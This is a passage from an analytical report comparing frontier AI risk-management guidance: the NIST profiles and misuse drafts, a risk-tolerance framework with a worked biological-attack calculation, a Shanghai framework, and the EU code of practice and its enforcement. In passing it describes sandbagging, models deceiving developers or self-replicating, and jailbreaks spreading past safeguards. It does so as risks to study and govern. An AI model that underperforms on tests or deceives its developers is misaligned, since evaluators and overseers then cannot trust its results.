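The advice on unmeasured risks guards against the common mistake of managing only the risks that have a score. The advice on risk limits is less complete. Barrett and colleagues quote NIST's view that where "catastrophic risks are present", development should stop until the developer can manage the risk. Any very capable model carries some chance of catastrophe, so a developer needs to know how high a chance is too high.

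Barrett and colleagues tested the first version by applying it to four models already on the market: GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. For each model, they rated how far the developer had fulfilled each step as high, medium or low, or as "unclear" where they found too little information, and gave written reasons for every rating. For version 1.1, they repeated the exercise on newer models and published it as a separate document.

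The exercise showed that outsiders can apply the guidance to a real model and explain their ratings. Barrett and colleagues claim little more than that it illustrates what the steps mean. They used only public information, so a poor rating may reflect what a company didn't disclose rather than what it did, a problem Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also had with the British menu. They also rated the models after release, too late to change any decision. A more informative test would be to give a development team the profile at the start of a project and record which decisions the profile changed.

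### Connecting a risk limit to a safeguard

Map 1.5 calls for an organisation to set a risk tolerance but doesn't explain how to use it when a new model arrives. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) provides a method. It borrows from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and divides a developer's work into identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the whole process. It recommends doing much of this before the final training run, when plans are easier to change.

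The method connects three quantities:

- **Risk tolerance** is the most risk that the developer will accept. Ideally it combines a probability, a severity and a period, such as a 1% chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people.
- A **key risk indicator** (KRI) is a measurable sign of how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a virology test.
- A **key control indicator** (KCI) is a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work, such as the share of attempted misuse that they stop.

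Controls include containment, such as securing the weights against theft; deployment measures, such as filtering dangerous requests; and assurance processes, which provide evidence that the model itself won't pursue harmful ends.

The developer sets thresholds for the two indicators in pairs. If the KRI reaches a level *k*, the KCI must reach a level *c*, and the developer chooses *c* so that the remaining risk stays within the tolerance *T*:

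if KRI ≥ *k*, then KCI ≥ *c*, where risk(*k*, *c*) ≤ *T*.

To find *c*, the developer needs a risk model, which lists the steps from the AI model to the harm and estimates the probability of each. Many company frameworks already have a capability threshold and a list of safeguards. Campos and colleagues add the calculation that shows why those safeguards are strong enough for that capability.

The following numbers are invented. A developer is willing to add 0.001 mass-casualty biological attacks a year to the world's risk, which means one in 1,000 years. It assumes that 20 people a year will try to use its model for such an attack. The KRI is the model's score on a virology test, and the KCI is the share of would-be attackers whom the safeguards stop. If the model raises each unhindered attacker's chance of success by *u*, the expected number of extra attacks per year is

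20 × *u* × (1 − *c*).

Setting this equal to 0.001 gives the required safeguard, *c* = 1 − 0.001/(20*u*).

| Test score (KRI) | Increase in each attacker's chance (*u*) | Extra attacks a year without safeguards | Attackers the safeguards must stop (KCI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.005 percentage points | 0.001 | None |
| 45% | 0.05 points | 0.01 | 90% |
| 60% | 0.5 points | 0.1 | 99% |
| 75% | 2.5 points | 0.5 | 99.8% |

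A model that scores 30% just meets the tolerance without any safeguards, so the first KRI threshold belongs there. A model that scores 60% may be released only if the safeguards stop 99% of attackers. The developer can test this by having a red team make 300 independent attempts. If the safeguards failed 1% of the time, the chance of no failures in 300 attempts would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so finding none is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. For a model that scores 75%, the same confidence takes about 1,500 attempts.

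The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are unreliable. If 200 people a year attempt an attack instead of 20, safeguards that stop 99% of them leave ten times the tolerated risk. It is even harder to estimate an attacker's chance of success from a test score. Real attempts also aren't independent. Once one attacker publishes a working jailbreak, the others can copy it, and safeguards that had stopped 99% of attackers may stop hardly any within days.

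The calculation is still useful because critics can see which assumptions to challenge. A biosecurity expert who thinks 20 attackers is too few can change the number and see how that affects the safeguards, which she can't do when a company says only that its safeguards are "appropriate". But the developer should publish a range for each input along with the result, because readers may otherwise mistake a series of guesses for a measurement.

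### NIST's draft guidance on misuse

NIST has also written guidance specifically for frontier developers, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1). The US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, issued a first draft in July 2024 and a second in January 2025. Both drafts cover deliberate misuse of general models that could help people cause serious harm, such as by building weapons, attacking computer systems or generating sexual images of children.

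The second draft has seven objectives and 20 practices, one fewer than the first. NIST lists recommendations under each practice, along with the records that would show what the developer did. The table gives one practice for each objective.

| Objective | Example of a practice | Example of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Identify potential misuse risk | Describe who might misuse the model, how, and with what result | The list of these threat profiles, and why it covers enough |
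| Plan to manage the risk | Match expected capabilities to safeguards | The criteria for choosing safeguards |
| Protect the model from unauthorised access | Keep security in proportion to the risk | A summary of security measures |
| Measure the risk | Have a red team try to defeat the safeguards | The team's goal, expertise, time and access |
| Mitigate the risk before deployment | Change or delay a release whose risk is too high | The basis for judging the risk acceptable |
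| Monitor and respond to misuse | Protect outside safety researchers from legal action | The published policy |
| Disclose risk-management practices | Publish regular transparency reports | The reports |

The last column covers how others can tell that the developer acted, which other guidance tends to skip. NIST also addresses a weakness of the British menu. A developer may replace a practice with an alternative and can document why the alternative is at least as effective, which lets reviewers tell a considered choice from an oversight.

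NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The Frontier Model Forum (2024) made four requests, all following its own brief on evaluations. Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation in Oxford, submitted *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which has the same main title as the draft. Schuett also led the 2023 survey of experts on company practice. SIIA, a software trade association, also commented, as did the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in MIRI's *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024).

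| Who commented | What they wanted | Second draft |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | An explicit focus on marginal risk | Applies only to the risk that a model adds |
| Frontier Model Forum | An explanation of which outside experts count | Still refers to "relevant experts" |
| Frontier Model Forum | A clearer warning that openness can help attackers | Tells developers to weigh openness against the exposure of sensitive data |
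| Frontier Model Forum | A distinction between models and finished systems | Recommends tests at both levels |
| Schuett and colleagues | Release decisions that don't depend on comparing risk estimates with risk thresholds | Replaces the practice on risk thresholds |
| Schuett and colleagues | A clearer definition of the models covered | Keeps the definition |
| SIIA | The label "aspirational" on practices that lack technical guidance | Has one general footnote and no labels on practices |
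| MIRI | Later guidance on accidents and misaligned models | Still covers deliberate misuse only |

The unchanged definition covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk". Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had already released at least 180 models of that size trained in the relevant way, but thought that few, if any, posed such a risk. Under this definition, a cautious company could spend months following guidance that its model doesn't need.

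Nobody outside NIST can tell which comment caused which change. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI development, says that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter rules, says in its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) that it also saw its feedback reflected. NIST summarised its main changes but did not match them to the comments or explain what it rejected, though the Institute of Medicine would require this.

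NIST's summary mentions more detail on evaluations, new appendices on chemical, biological and cyber risks, and advice for other companies in the supply chain. It leaves out several places where the wording became weaker:

- In the first draft, NIST asked each developer to identify an unacceptable level of misuse risk and define a threshold for every threat profile. In the second, the developer matches capabilities to safeguards and considers its risk tolerance along the way.
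- The first draft called for red teams of independent outside experts. In the second, independence is one factor to consider.
- NIST first wanted developers to share information with independent recipients who could make shortcomings public. It later suggested sharing with other developers and businesses "as appropriate".
- A developer with an unacceptable risk could originally modify, delay or cancel a release. The corresponding passage in the second draft mentions only modifying or delaying it, although an appendix still lists stopping development as a possible measure.

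There is a good argument for the first of these changes. Schuett and colleagues preferred thresholds that could include capabilities as well as estimated risks, and the invented biological example shows how fragile a risk estimate can be. But a capability threshold also depends on a judgement about risk. When a developer decides that a model with a certain score needs a certain filter, it has implicitly accepted the remaining danger. In the terms of Campos and colleagues, NIST kept the two indicators but gave less attention to the tolerance that connects them, which leaves readers little basis for disputing whether a safeguard is "adequate".

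The new focus on marginal risk also allows the "risk creep" that the Forum itself described a few months later, because NIST tells developers to compare their model with the tools attackers already have, including existing AI models. NIST does ask developers to update their estimates as the wider situation changes, but it sets no fixed year for comparison.

NIST appears never to have finished AI 800-1. It released the second draft on 15 January 2025, and five days later the new administration rescinded the executive order behind it. Comments closed on 15 March. The policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists no later step in its entry *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, so the document is best cited as a draft.

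The institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has continued the series with AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests that NIST (2026) announced in January. The center said it did not plan to publish the comments it received. If it keeps to that plan, outsiders won't be able to compare, even roughly, the changes commenters requested with the changes made to the draft.

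### A framework from Shanghai

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, published their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in 2025. It follows the usual order of identifying, analysing, evaluating and reducing risks. Its distinctive feature is that it describes each risk in three parts: the environment in which the model works, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. For example, a model might have access to laboratory equipment (environment), a user might want to make a toxin (source), and the model might be able to plan the synthesis (capability). The same model would pose a smaller risk without access to the equipment.

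The model itself can also be the source of the threat. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applied version 1.0 of the framework to seven areas of risk, including cyber attacks, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation, and models that deceive their developers or copy themselves. NIST limited AI 800-1 to deliberate misuse, which excludes most dangers of that last kind.

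The framework has two thresholds for each area. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a danger that the developer should not tolerate. In the green zone, below the yellow line, normal deployment and monitoring are enough. Between the lines, the developer strengthens its safeguards and restricts deployment. Beyond the red line, it suspends development, deployment or both. The zones make it clear what a manager should do, provided that the tests place the model in the right one.

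In the 2025 tests, no model crossed the yellow line for cyber attacks or uncontrolled AI research, while most crossed it for persuasion and manipulation. On biological and chemical risks, Chen and colleagues couldn't rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone, and said a firmer conclusion would require detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Acknowledging this uncertainty was better than assigning a colour without enough evidence. The models tested are now old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

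Liu, Yu and colleagues published an updated technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, in February 2026. Its version number, 1.5, applies to the report, not the framework. The new report has more detailed tests, but for only five risks: cyber attacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication. It omits biological and chemical weapons, which the first report had identified as needing more work. The researchers may be covering that subject elsewhere, but someone who reads only the update would miss the least settled result of the first round.

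The Chinese framework is useful evidence that developers in different political systems can organise this work in similar ways. It is not entirely independent evidence, because Zhou Bowen, who co-wrote the 2026 report, and Concordia AI's Brian Tse both sit on the committee of the Singapore Consensus.

### Complete headings, thin evidence

The main advantage of starting from a standard is that it covers topics an author might otherwise miss. Someone interested in model evaluations might never think to include emergency drills, payments to people who find weaknesses, or protections for employees who report problems. NIST includes all three under its objective on monitoring and response.

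The familiar form also saves work for companies and auditors. Barrett and colleagues published a document that matches their advice to ISO/IEC 23894 (an international standard on AI risk), the EU's AI Act, and commitments that companies made in Seoul. A developer that keeps records under NIST's headings can reuse many of them when an auditor asks about another standard.

A standard's headings help authors remember only the topics they cover, and new dangers may not fit under them. In version 1.1, Barrett and colleagues added material on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. They placed it under Map 5.1, on the likelihood and size of impacts, and Govern 2.1, on roles and lines of communication, though an engineer who wants to know whether a test result is genuine would probably look under Measure.

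A complete playbook can also make weak advice look as well supported as strong advice. NIST tells developers to keep test questions out of the training data because a model may otherwise memorise the answers. It also suggests a "margin of safety" between the estimated risk and the real one, but gives no method for calculating it. Both appear as numbered recommendations in the same format. NIST acknowledges elsewhere that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques exist to test them under real conditions, but a manager who reads only the list will miss that warning.

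SIIA's proposed label would help with this, although SIIA is a trade association and may hope that companies will treat "aspirational" guidance as optional. GRADE offers a better solution by rating evidence and advice separately. A playbook could then state that nobody has measured how well a precaution works and still explain why developers should take it. Neither NIST nor Barrett and colleagues rate certainty this way. Barrett and colleagues do set priorities, but a high-priority step may not be well tested.

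*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a paper from Oxford, would help an author find the weak entries in a playbook. It lists unsolved problems and identifies who is best placed to work on each, including developers, regulators and standards bodies. According to its summary, it proposes no specific solutions. An author could check each action in the playbook against this list and mark those that depend on an unsolved problem.

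Auditors can also have trouble telling a careful list of threat profiles from a careless one. Suppose two developers each produce a list of ten. One spent three months on it with virologists and former intelligence officers, and the other had a chatbot write it in an afternoon. Both would pass an audit that checks only whether the list exists. NIST asks developers to explain why their list covers enough, which would help an auditor who knows the subject tell the two apart, but an auditor without that knowledge could still pass both.

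Sometimes the best entry under a heading is an admission that there is no remedy. Manage 2.4 calls for a way to deactivate a faulty system, but Barrett and colleagues state that developers who publish a model's weights can't shut down the systems that others build with those weights. Developers learn more from this than from an instruction to maintain a deactivation plan.

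## Drafting guidance that the law refers to

A developer can ignore the Berkeley profile or NIST's draft on misuse without breaking the law. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary, but it describes how companies can meet duties they already have under the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine companies that neglect those duties. A company's lawyers will probably read every line of such a text, so it has to define words like "appropriate" that other guidance leaves undefined.

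The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter covers largely the same topics as the Frontier Model Forum's briefs. It applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities and large enough to have a significant impact on the EU market. In July 2025 the drafters gave OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples.

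### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and gave the drafters until 2 May 2025 to finish the code of practice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI, chose 13 outside experts to chair the working groups and write the text. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office selected them partly for their independence, "including absence of financial interests". Nine of the 13 wrote the safety chapter, under the chairs Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald.

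This is stricter about financial conflicts of interest than the Institute of Medicine's standard, which allows a minority of panel members to have conflicts. But Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the Singapore committee, so the code is not an independent check on the other guidance documents.

Nearly 1,000 people and organisations joined the opening meeting, and participants could comment on each draft in meetings or in writing.

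| Date | Step | Written submissions |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First consultation closes | 427 |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | Due by 30 March |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text | None |

The final text came ten weeks late, and only three weeks before the duties it explains took effect.

Developers had more access than anyone else outside the drafting group. The European Commission's official account of the process, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, calls them the "main addressees" of the code. In every drafting round, the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the meetings open to all participants. The Commission promised in *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) to share minutes of these workshops with all participants. In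 the last round, the chairs also planned workshops for civil society groups and for companies that build on other firms' models (*Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, European Commission, 2025).

The separate workshops are defensible because a developer can tell a drafter that a test would take three months or that a safeguard doesn't exist yet. Minutes also let other participants see what the companies asked for, which readers of the Forum's briefs can't do. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that industry groups largely found the code too restrictive, while civil society and safety advocates thought the drafters had deferred too much to technology companies. These complaints don't show that the drafters found the right balance, because both groups had reason to push for changes whatever the text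 said.

### What changed between drafts

In December 2024 the drafters added preliminary examples of key performance indicators, numbers that show how well a company carries out a measure. By March they had removed them, told readers not to expect any in the final version, and said they had "sharpened" the reporting commitments instead.

One indicator might have been the share of reported jailbreaks that a company fixes within 30 days. The AI Office could have compared companies quickly on that figure, whereas it has to read and understand a written report. However, one of the drafters' principles was to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics", since a company can improve a number without improving safety. A developer could improve its jailbreak score, for example, by making jailbreaks harder to report.

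The number of commitments in the safety chapter fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text. Some of this reduction was reorganisation. For example, the third draft had a separate commitment to assess risks throughout a model's life, and the final text includes that duty in a measure on carrying out the company's safety framework. The commitment to adopt a "Safety and Security Framework" became stricter, at least in its wording, because the framework must now be "state-of-the-art". The clearest loss is in the copyright chapter. Covington's *AI Office Publishes Final Version of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that signatories no longer promise to obtain adequate information about training content that others collected.

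In the third draft's opening statement, the chairs describe their changes as streamlining, clarification and added detail. Like NIST, they don't link any change to a particular comment, but outsiders can at least compare the published drafts line by line.

The chairs also say that they drew on the literature on AI governance, international approaches, industry practice and the experience of developers. They describe no systematic search, and the final chapter does not rate the evidence behind its measures. A medical panel that finds no good studies can decline to make a recommendation, but the Act already requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so the drafters had to offer some way of doing it. They could still have marked the measures with the weakest support.

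The drafters also did not control who would have to follow the chapter. They wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the chairs cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that level within a few years. The chairs asked the Commission to raise the threshold or find a better one. Otherwise, measures designed for the richest developers could apply to firms whose models are far from the frontier.

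### From commitment to evidence

Zacherl (2025), in *Code of Practice*, reproduces the final text on an unofficial website. (He was one of the vice-chairs.) Each commitment sets an aim, and the measures under it describe how to achieve the aim. Other measures then require the company to report or record what it did. Tests of a dangerous capability show how the parts connect:

1. The company commits to analysing each systemic risk that it has identified.
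2. A measure requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations. An appendix adds that testers must try to draw out the model's abilities as skilfully as the relevant attackers would, and gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.
3. In a Model Report to the AI Office, the company describes how it ran and scored the tests. It includes all relevant results and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.
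4. The company keeps a detailed description of the tests for at least ten years after the model goes on the market. If the AI Office asks, it must also justify its choice of method.

The random samples are a particularly good idea. A model may score low on a virology test because it knows little virology, because it refused to answer, or because the testing software had a bug. An engineer at the AI Office may be able to tell which by reading a few answers, and because the samples are random, the company can't pick the most reassuring ones.

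Other commitments follow the same pattern.

| Commitment | What the measures require | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether risks are acceptable | Define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin | A detailed justification in the Model Report, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold |
| Protect the model from theft | Encrypt the weights and restrict access to them, or achieve the same protection by other means | A description of the protections, with a justification for each substitute |
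| Report serious incidents | Send a first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cyber breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The dated report, and records kept for at least five years |

These measures do well on the four questions about usable advice. The incident rule, for example, specifies the actor (the developer), the trigger (learning of its model's involvement), the action, and a deadline that anyone with the file can check. But few outsiders will have the file, because the unredacted Model Report goes to the AI Office and the company publishes a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if the company first sends an interim version. Officials may therefore read the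 full reasons for a release after customers have started using the model.

The code is much less exact about how much risk is acceptable. A company may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, but it writes the criteria itself. The code does restore the connection between risk tolerance and safeguards that NIST's second draft loosened, by requiring a company to explain how its tiers keep the risk acceptable. Yet one signatory could tolerate a hundred times as much risk as another, and both could submit a coherent justification. The AI Office would then have to decide whether the more tolerant signatory had breached the Act.

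### How the drafters defined "state of the art"

Three definitions in the glossary determine how much a company has to do:

- **Best practice** is whatever is "accepted amongst providers" of systemic-risk models as the best way to assess and reduce those risks at the time.
- **State of the art** is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- **Appropriate** means suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether the company uses best practice, the state of the art or something newer.

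The distinction matters because model evaluations, risk modelling and risk estimates must be at least state-of-the-art, while safeguards against misuse must be "appropriate". Suppose every developer tests a model with five wordings of each question, and researchers then show that 50 wordings reveal dangerous abilities that five miss. A company that keeps using five can't defend itself by pointing to its competitors, because the state of the art has advanced. With a filter for dangerous requests, the company could at least argue that the filter everybody uses is appropriate.

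That argument would not always succeed. In the chapter's introductory principles, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will "often" have to meet the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. The filter must also withstand determined attempts to get round it. But the company's lawyers could still rely on the word "often" in their argument.

The code does not explain how a new method reaches the "forefront". A test described in a recent preprint might be the most advanced available, or it might fail when a second team tries it. Under GRADE, a guideline panel would rate how certain it is that the new test works better than the old one. The code has no such step, so a company could choose an impressive new method over a reliable old one and claim to have met the higher standard.

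The code also names outside guidance. When a company reports on its security, it must explain how far its protections align with relevant international standards or "other relevant guidance", and the code gives RAND's report on securing model weights as an example. That report began as research advice, and a company may now cite it to a regulator.

### What a signature gives a company

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies that sign the code will have a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

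Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the law, since the code states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only a European harmonised standard provides the stronger benefit of a presumption of conformity (European Commission, 2024). A company that follows such a standard can expect the regulator to start by assuming that it complies. The third draft of the code describes it as a possible "bridge" until a standard exists.

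Companies that don't sign have the same duties under the Act, but they have to show by other means that they meet them. Wilson Sonsini's *EU Releases Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) warns that these companies may face heightened scrutiny. The maximum fine for breaching the duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

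### Who signed and who refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 initial signatories. In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The total is a poor measure of the safety chapter's reach, since most of the other signatories are smaller firms whose models probably don't carry systemic risk. Neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek is on the list.

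xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show in other ways that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. Meta refused to sign anything. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from a Dutch organisation that works on AI policy, Meta was concerned that taking part could harm AI innovation in Europe. Meta is the only one of the Frontier Model Forum's six members missing from the list. xAI does not belong to the Forum, yet it accepted the chapter on safety. Membership of an industry body is therefore a poor guide to which companies will accept guidance with legal consequences.

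### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. To prepare for enforcement, it adopted procedural rules on 20 July 2026 that cover how it will get access to models for its own tests (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026) describes a new enforcement team of 38 people. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines.

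The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The Mondaq article describes two sets of requests. One set covered security, independent evaluations and monitoring models after release, and went to companies including developers of some of the world's most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

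Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from over 30 companies, some of them Chinese. Arab 48 says these replies cover safety and security, but Mondaq links the figure of 30 to copyright and training data, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about safety. A request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can then evaluate the model itself.

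The AI Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which the chairs of the safety chapter asked for when they finished the code. The chairs also wanted the office to have a much larger staff, with 100 people in the AI safety unit alone.

### Laws that mention best practice without defining it

California's Senate Bill 53 refers to guidance less directly. It requires a large frontier developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, its approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". That clause doesn't name any of these standards or practices, and the legislature didn't set up a group to write them.

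The law requires developers to describe their approach. A company that writes "we regularly review industry guidance" has arguably done so, even if it never changes anything. But the law also requires developers to comply with their own frameworks. If a company writes that it follows the Forum's brief on agent security, the advice in that brief becomes part of a promise that the state can enforce. How much the state can enforce then depends on how precisely the brief is worded. Readers of a framework should therefore check whether it gives the title and date of each guidance document and states which recommendations the company has adopted.

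The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. The Associated Press reported that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) had agreed on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force". Meta had refused the European code but signed this accord. One plausible reason is that no regulator can fine a company for breaking it. The accord could still affect guidance indirectly, because an external auditor needs criteria and could easily find them in papers written by the industry.

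### Could industry briefs become the legal benchmark?

If a legislature requires "best practice" without defining it, a company, an auditor or a judge may look for a written version. The Frontier Model Forum has published several. A developer that followed them could claim to have done everything the law required, even though its own trade association wrote the standard. That standard might also be easy to meet, since even the combined best practice of twelve developers scored modestly.

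The European glossary partly supports this worry because it defines best practice as what developers accept among themselves. If all the leading firms endorsed a Forum brief, that would be strong evidence of acceptance, even if the practice it described did not work.

Regulators can't write these rules without practitioners. The chairs of the safety chapter praised the AI Office's staff but said they were so busy with urgent deadlines that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030. Some of the code's most useful details also depend on practical experience. For example, the code defines one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced professionals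 who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation, and a company can't plan a defence against such a team unless somebody knows what it can do.

The European process shows that regulators can consult practitioners without letting them decide. Companies explained their work in workshops, while people with no financial interest in the outcome wrote the text. The drafters also treated "state of the art" as a higher standard than "best practice", so agreement among developers is not enough for the most important tests.

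Industry could still regain influence when the AI Office enforces the code. Each company justifies its own methods, and an official with a long queue of Model Reports may accept any method that looks familiar. She can challenge a method more easily if somebody outside the industry has published a better one, so guidance from universities and research institutes is useful to a regulator even when no developer follows it yet.

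So far, the code looks more likely than any industry brief to become the benchmark in Europe. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers before the AI Office, says the office expects them either to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Strictly, a company that hasn't signed has to comply with the Act but not with the chapters. If Mätzler is right, however, even Meta, which rejected the code, will have to explain its practices in terms of it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the safety chapter as a "minimum standard of practice" that might shape expectations worldwide. California has no comparable text, so the Forum's briefs have a better chance of becoming the benchmark there.

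A writer of voluntary guidance can't prevent a lawyer from quoting it later, but can make it harder to misuse by stating whether a practice is sufficient as well as how common it is. If the guidance said that every firm tested with too few wordings, no company could cite it as evidence that this was the best anyone knew how to do.

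## Weighing the evidence for one recommendation: outside testing before release

To say whether a practice is sufficient, and not only how common it is, a writer needs evidence about what it achieves. Nearly every guidance document favours outside testing before release in some form, and 98% of the experts in the 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues supported outside audits. However, none of the main documents weighs the evidence for such testing as a clinical guideline panel would.

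### The question in clinical form

A panel would first turn the advice into a question that a study could answer:

- **Population:** new models that the developer's own tests place near or above a capability threshold.
- **Intervention:** people who do not work for the developer choose and run their own tests, and report before the developer decides on release.
- **Comparison:** the developer tests the same model alone.
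- **Outcome:** severe harm that the model causes or assists after release.

This question excludes much of what companies call outside testing. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions for outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests or checking its reasoning, challenge its claims with their own methods, or provide expertise that its staff lack. A virologist who writes test questions for a company provides expertise but may never learn how the model scored. The Forum also accepts some open-ended testing by a company's own employees if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original tests. Two companies could therefore both report a "third-party assessment" after doing very different things.

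Anyone evaluating outside testing needs to choose the outcome measure as carefully as the intervention. The number of flaws that testers find is available within weeks, but a high count doesn't show that testing prevented harm. Similarly, a cancer screening test can find more tumours without saving lives, since some tumours would never have caused trouble and others kill despite early treatment. An outside team could find fifty ways past a model's safeguards, and the developer could repair all fifty, while attackers use one that the team missed.

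### What the documents advise, and on what evidence

| Document | Advice on outside testing | When a company can do without it | Evidence offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, 2025 report | Outsiders can confirm, challenge or supplement the developer's tests "where appropriate" | When the company thinks it inappropriate | Members' practices; no studies |
| European Commission, code of practice | Independent outside evaluators must test models with systemic risk | The model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or no qualified evaluator is available | No rating of the evidence |
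| Casper and Mindermann, main report | Outside testers play "an important role"; researchers should build secure ways to give them access | Not stated; the report sets research priorities | Papers on access and auditing methods |
| Barrett and colleagues, general-purpose AI profile | Use red teams, and apply controls such as independent audits | Left to the developer, though both steps are high priority | Literature, industry practice and the writers' judgement |

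The European wording is the only one that a company could clearly break. The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models* quotes a looser first draft, in which companies promised "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" and were left to decide how much was sufficient. The European think tank interface argued for outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search failed to find a qualified assessor. It reasoned that a firm requirement would give new testing organisations the confidence to enter the market.

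That exemption could matter a great deal, because qualified testers are scarce. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. If every developer had to hire a team in the same month, some would try and fail to find one.

The Frontier Model Forum had access to better evidence than it published. It writes that repeating a company's tests "often reveals subtle but important issues", such as errors in the original software, but it describes no specific case and gives no count. It also promised a further paper matching its terms to those that other industries use for testing and accreditation. Its list of publications does not include such a paper, so readers still have to work out for themselves how "confirmatory assessment" relates to the terms used in, for example, aircraft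 certification.

The documents also have authors in common. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists Casper, Mindermann and Bengio as co-authors, along with Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, two vice-chairs of the European safety chapter (drafters listed in Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Other co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which carry out this kind of assessment and would get more work if companies took the advice. The advice may well be right, but a clinical guideline panel would record that interest.

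### Evidence that the hazard exists

A case for outside testing needs evidence that a model can do harm, that a test can measure the danger, and that testing by outsiders reduces harm. There may be good evidence for one of these claims and none for the others.

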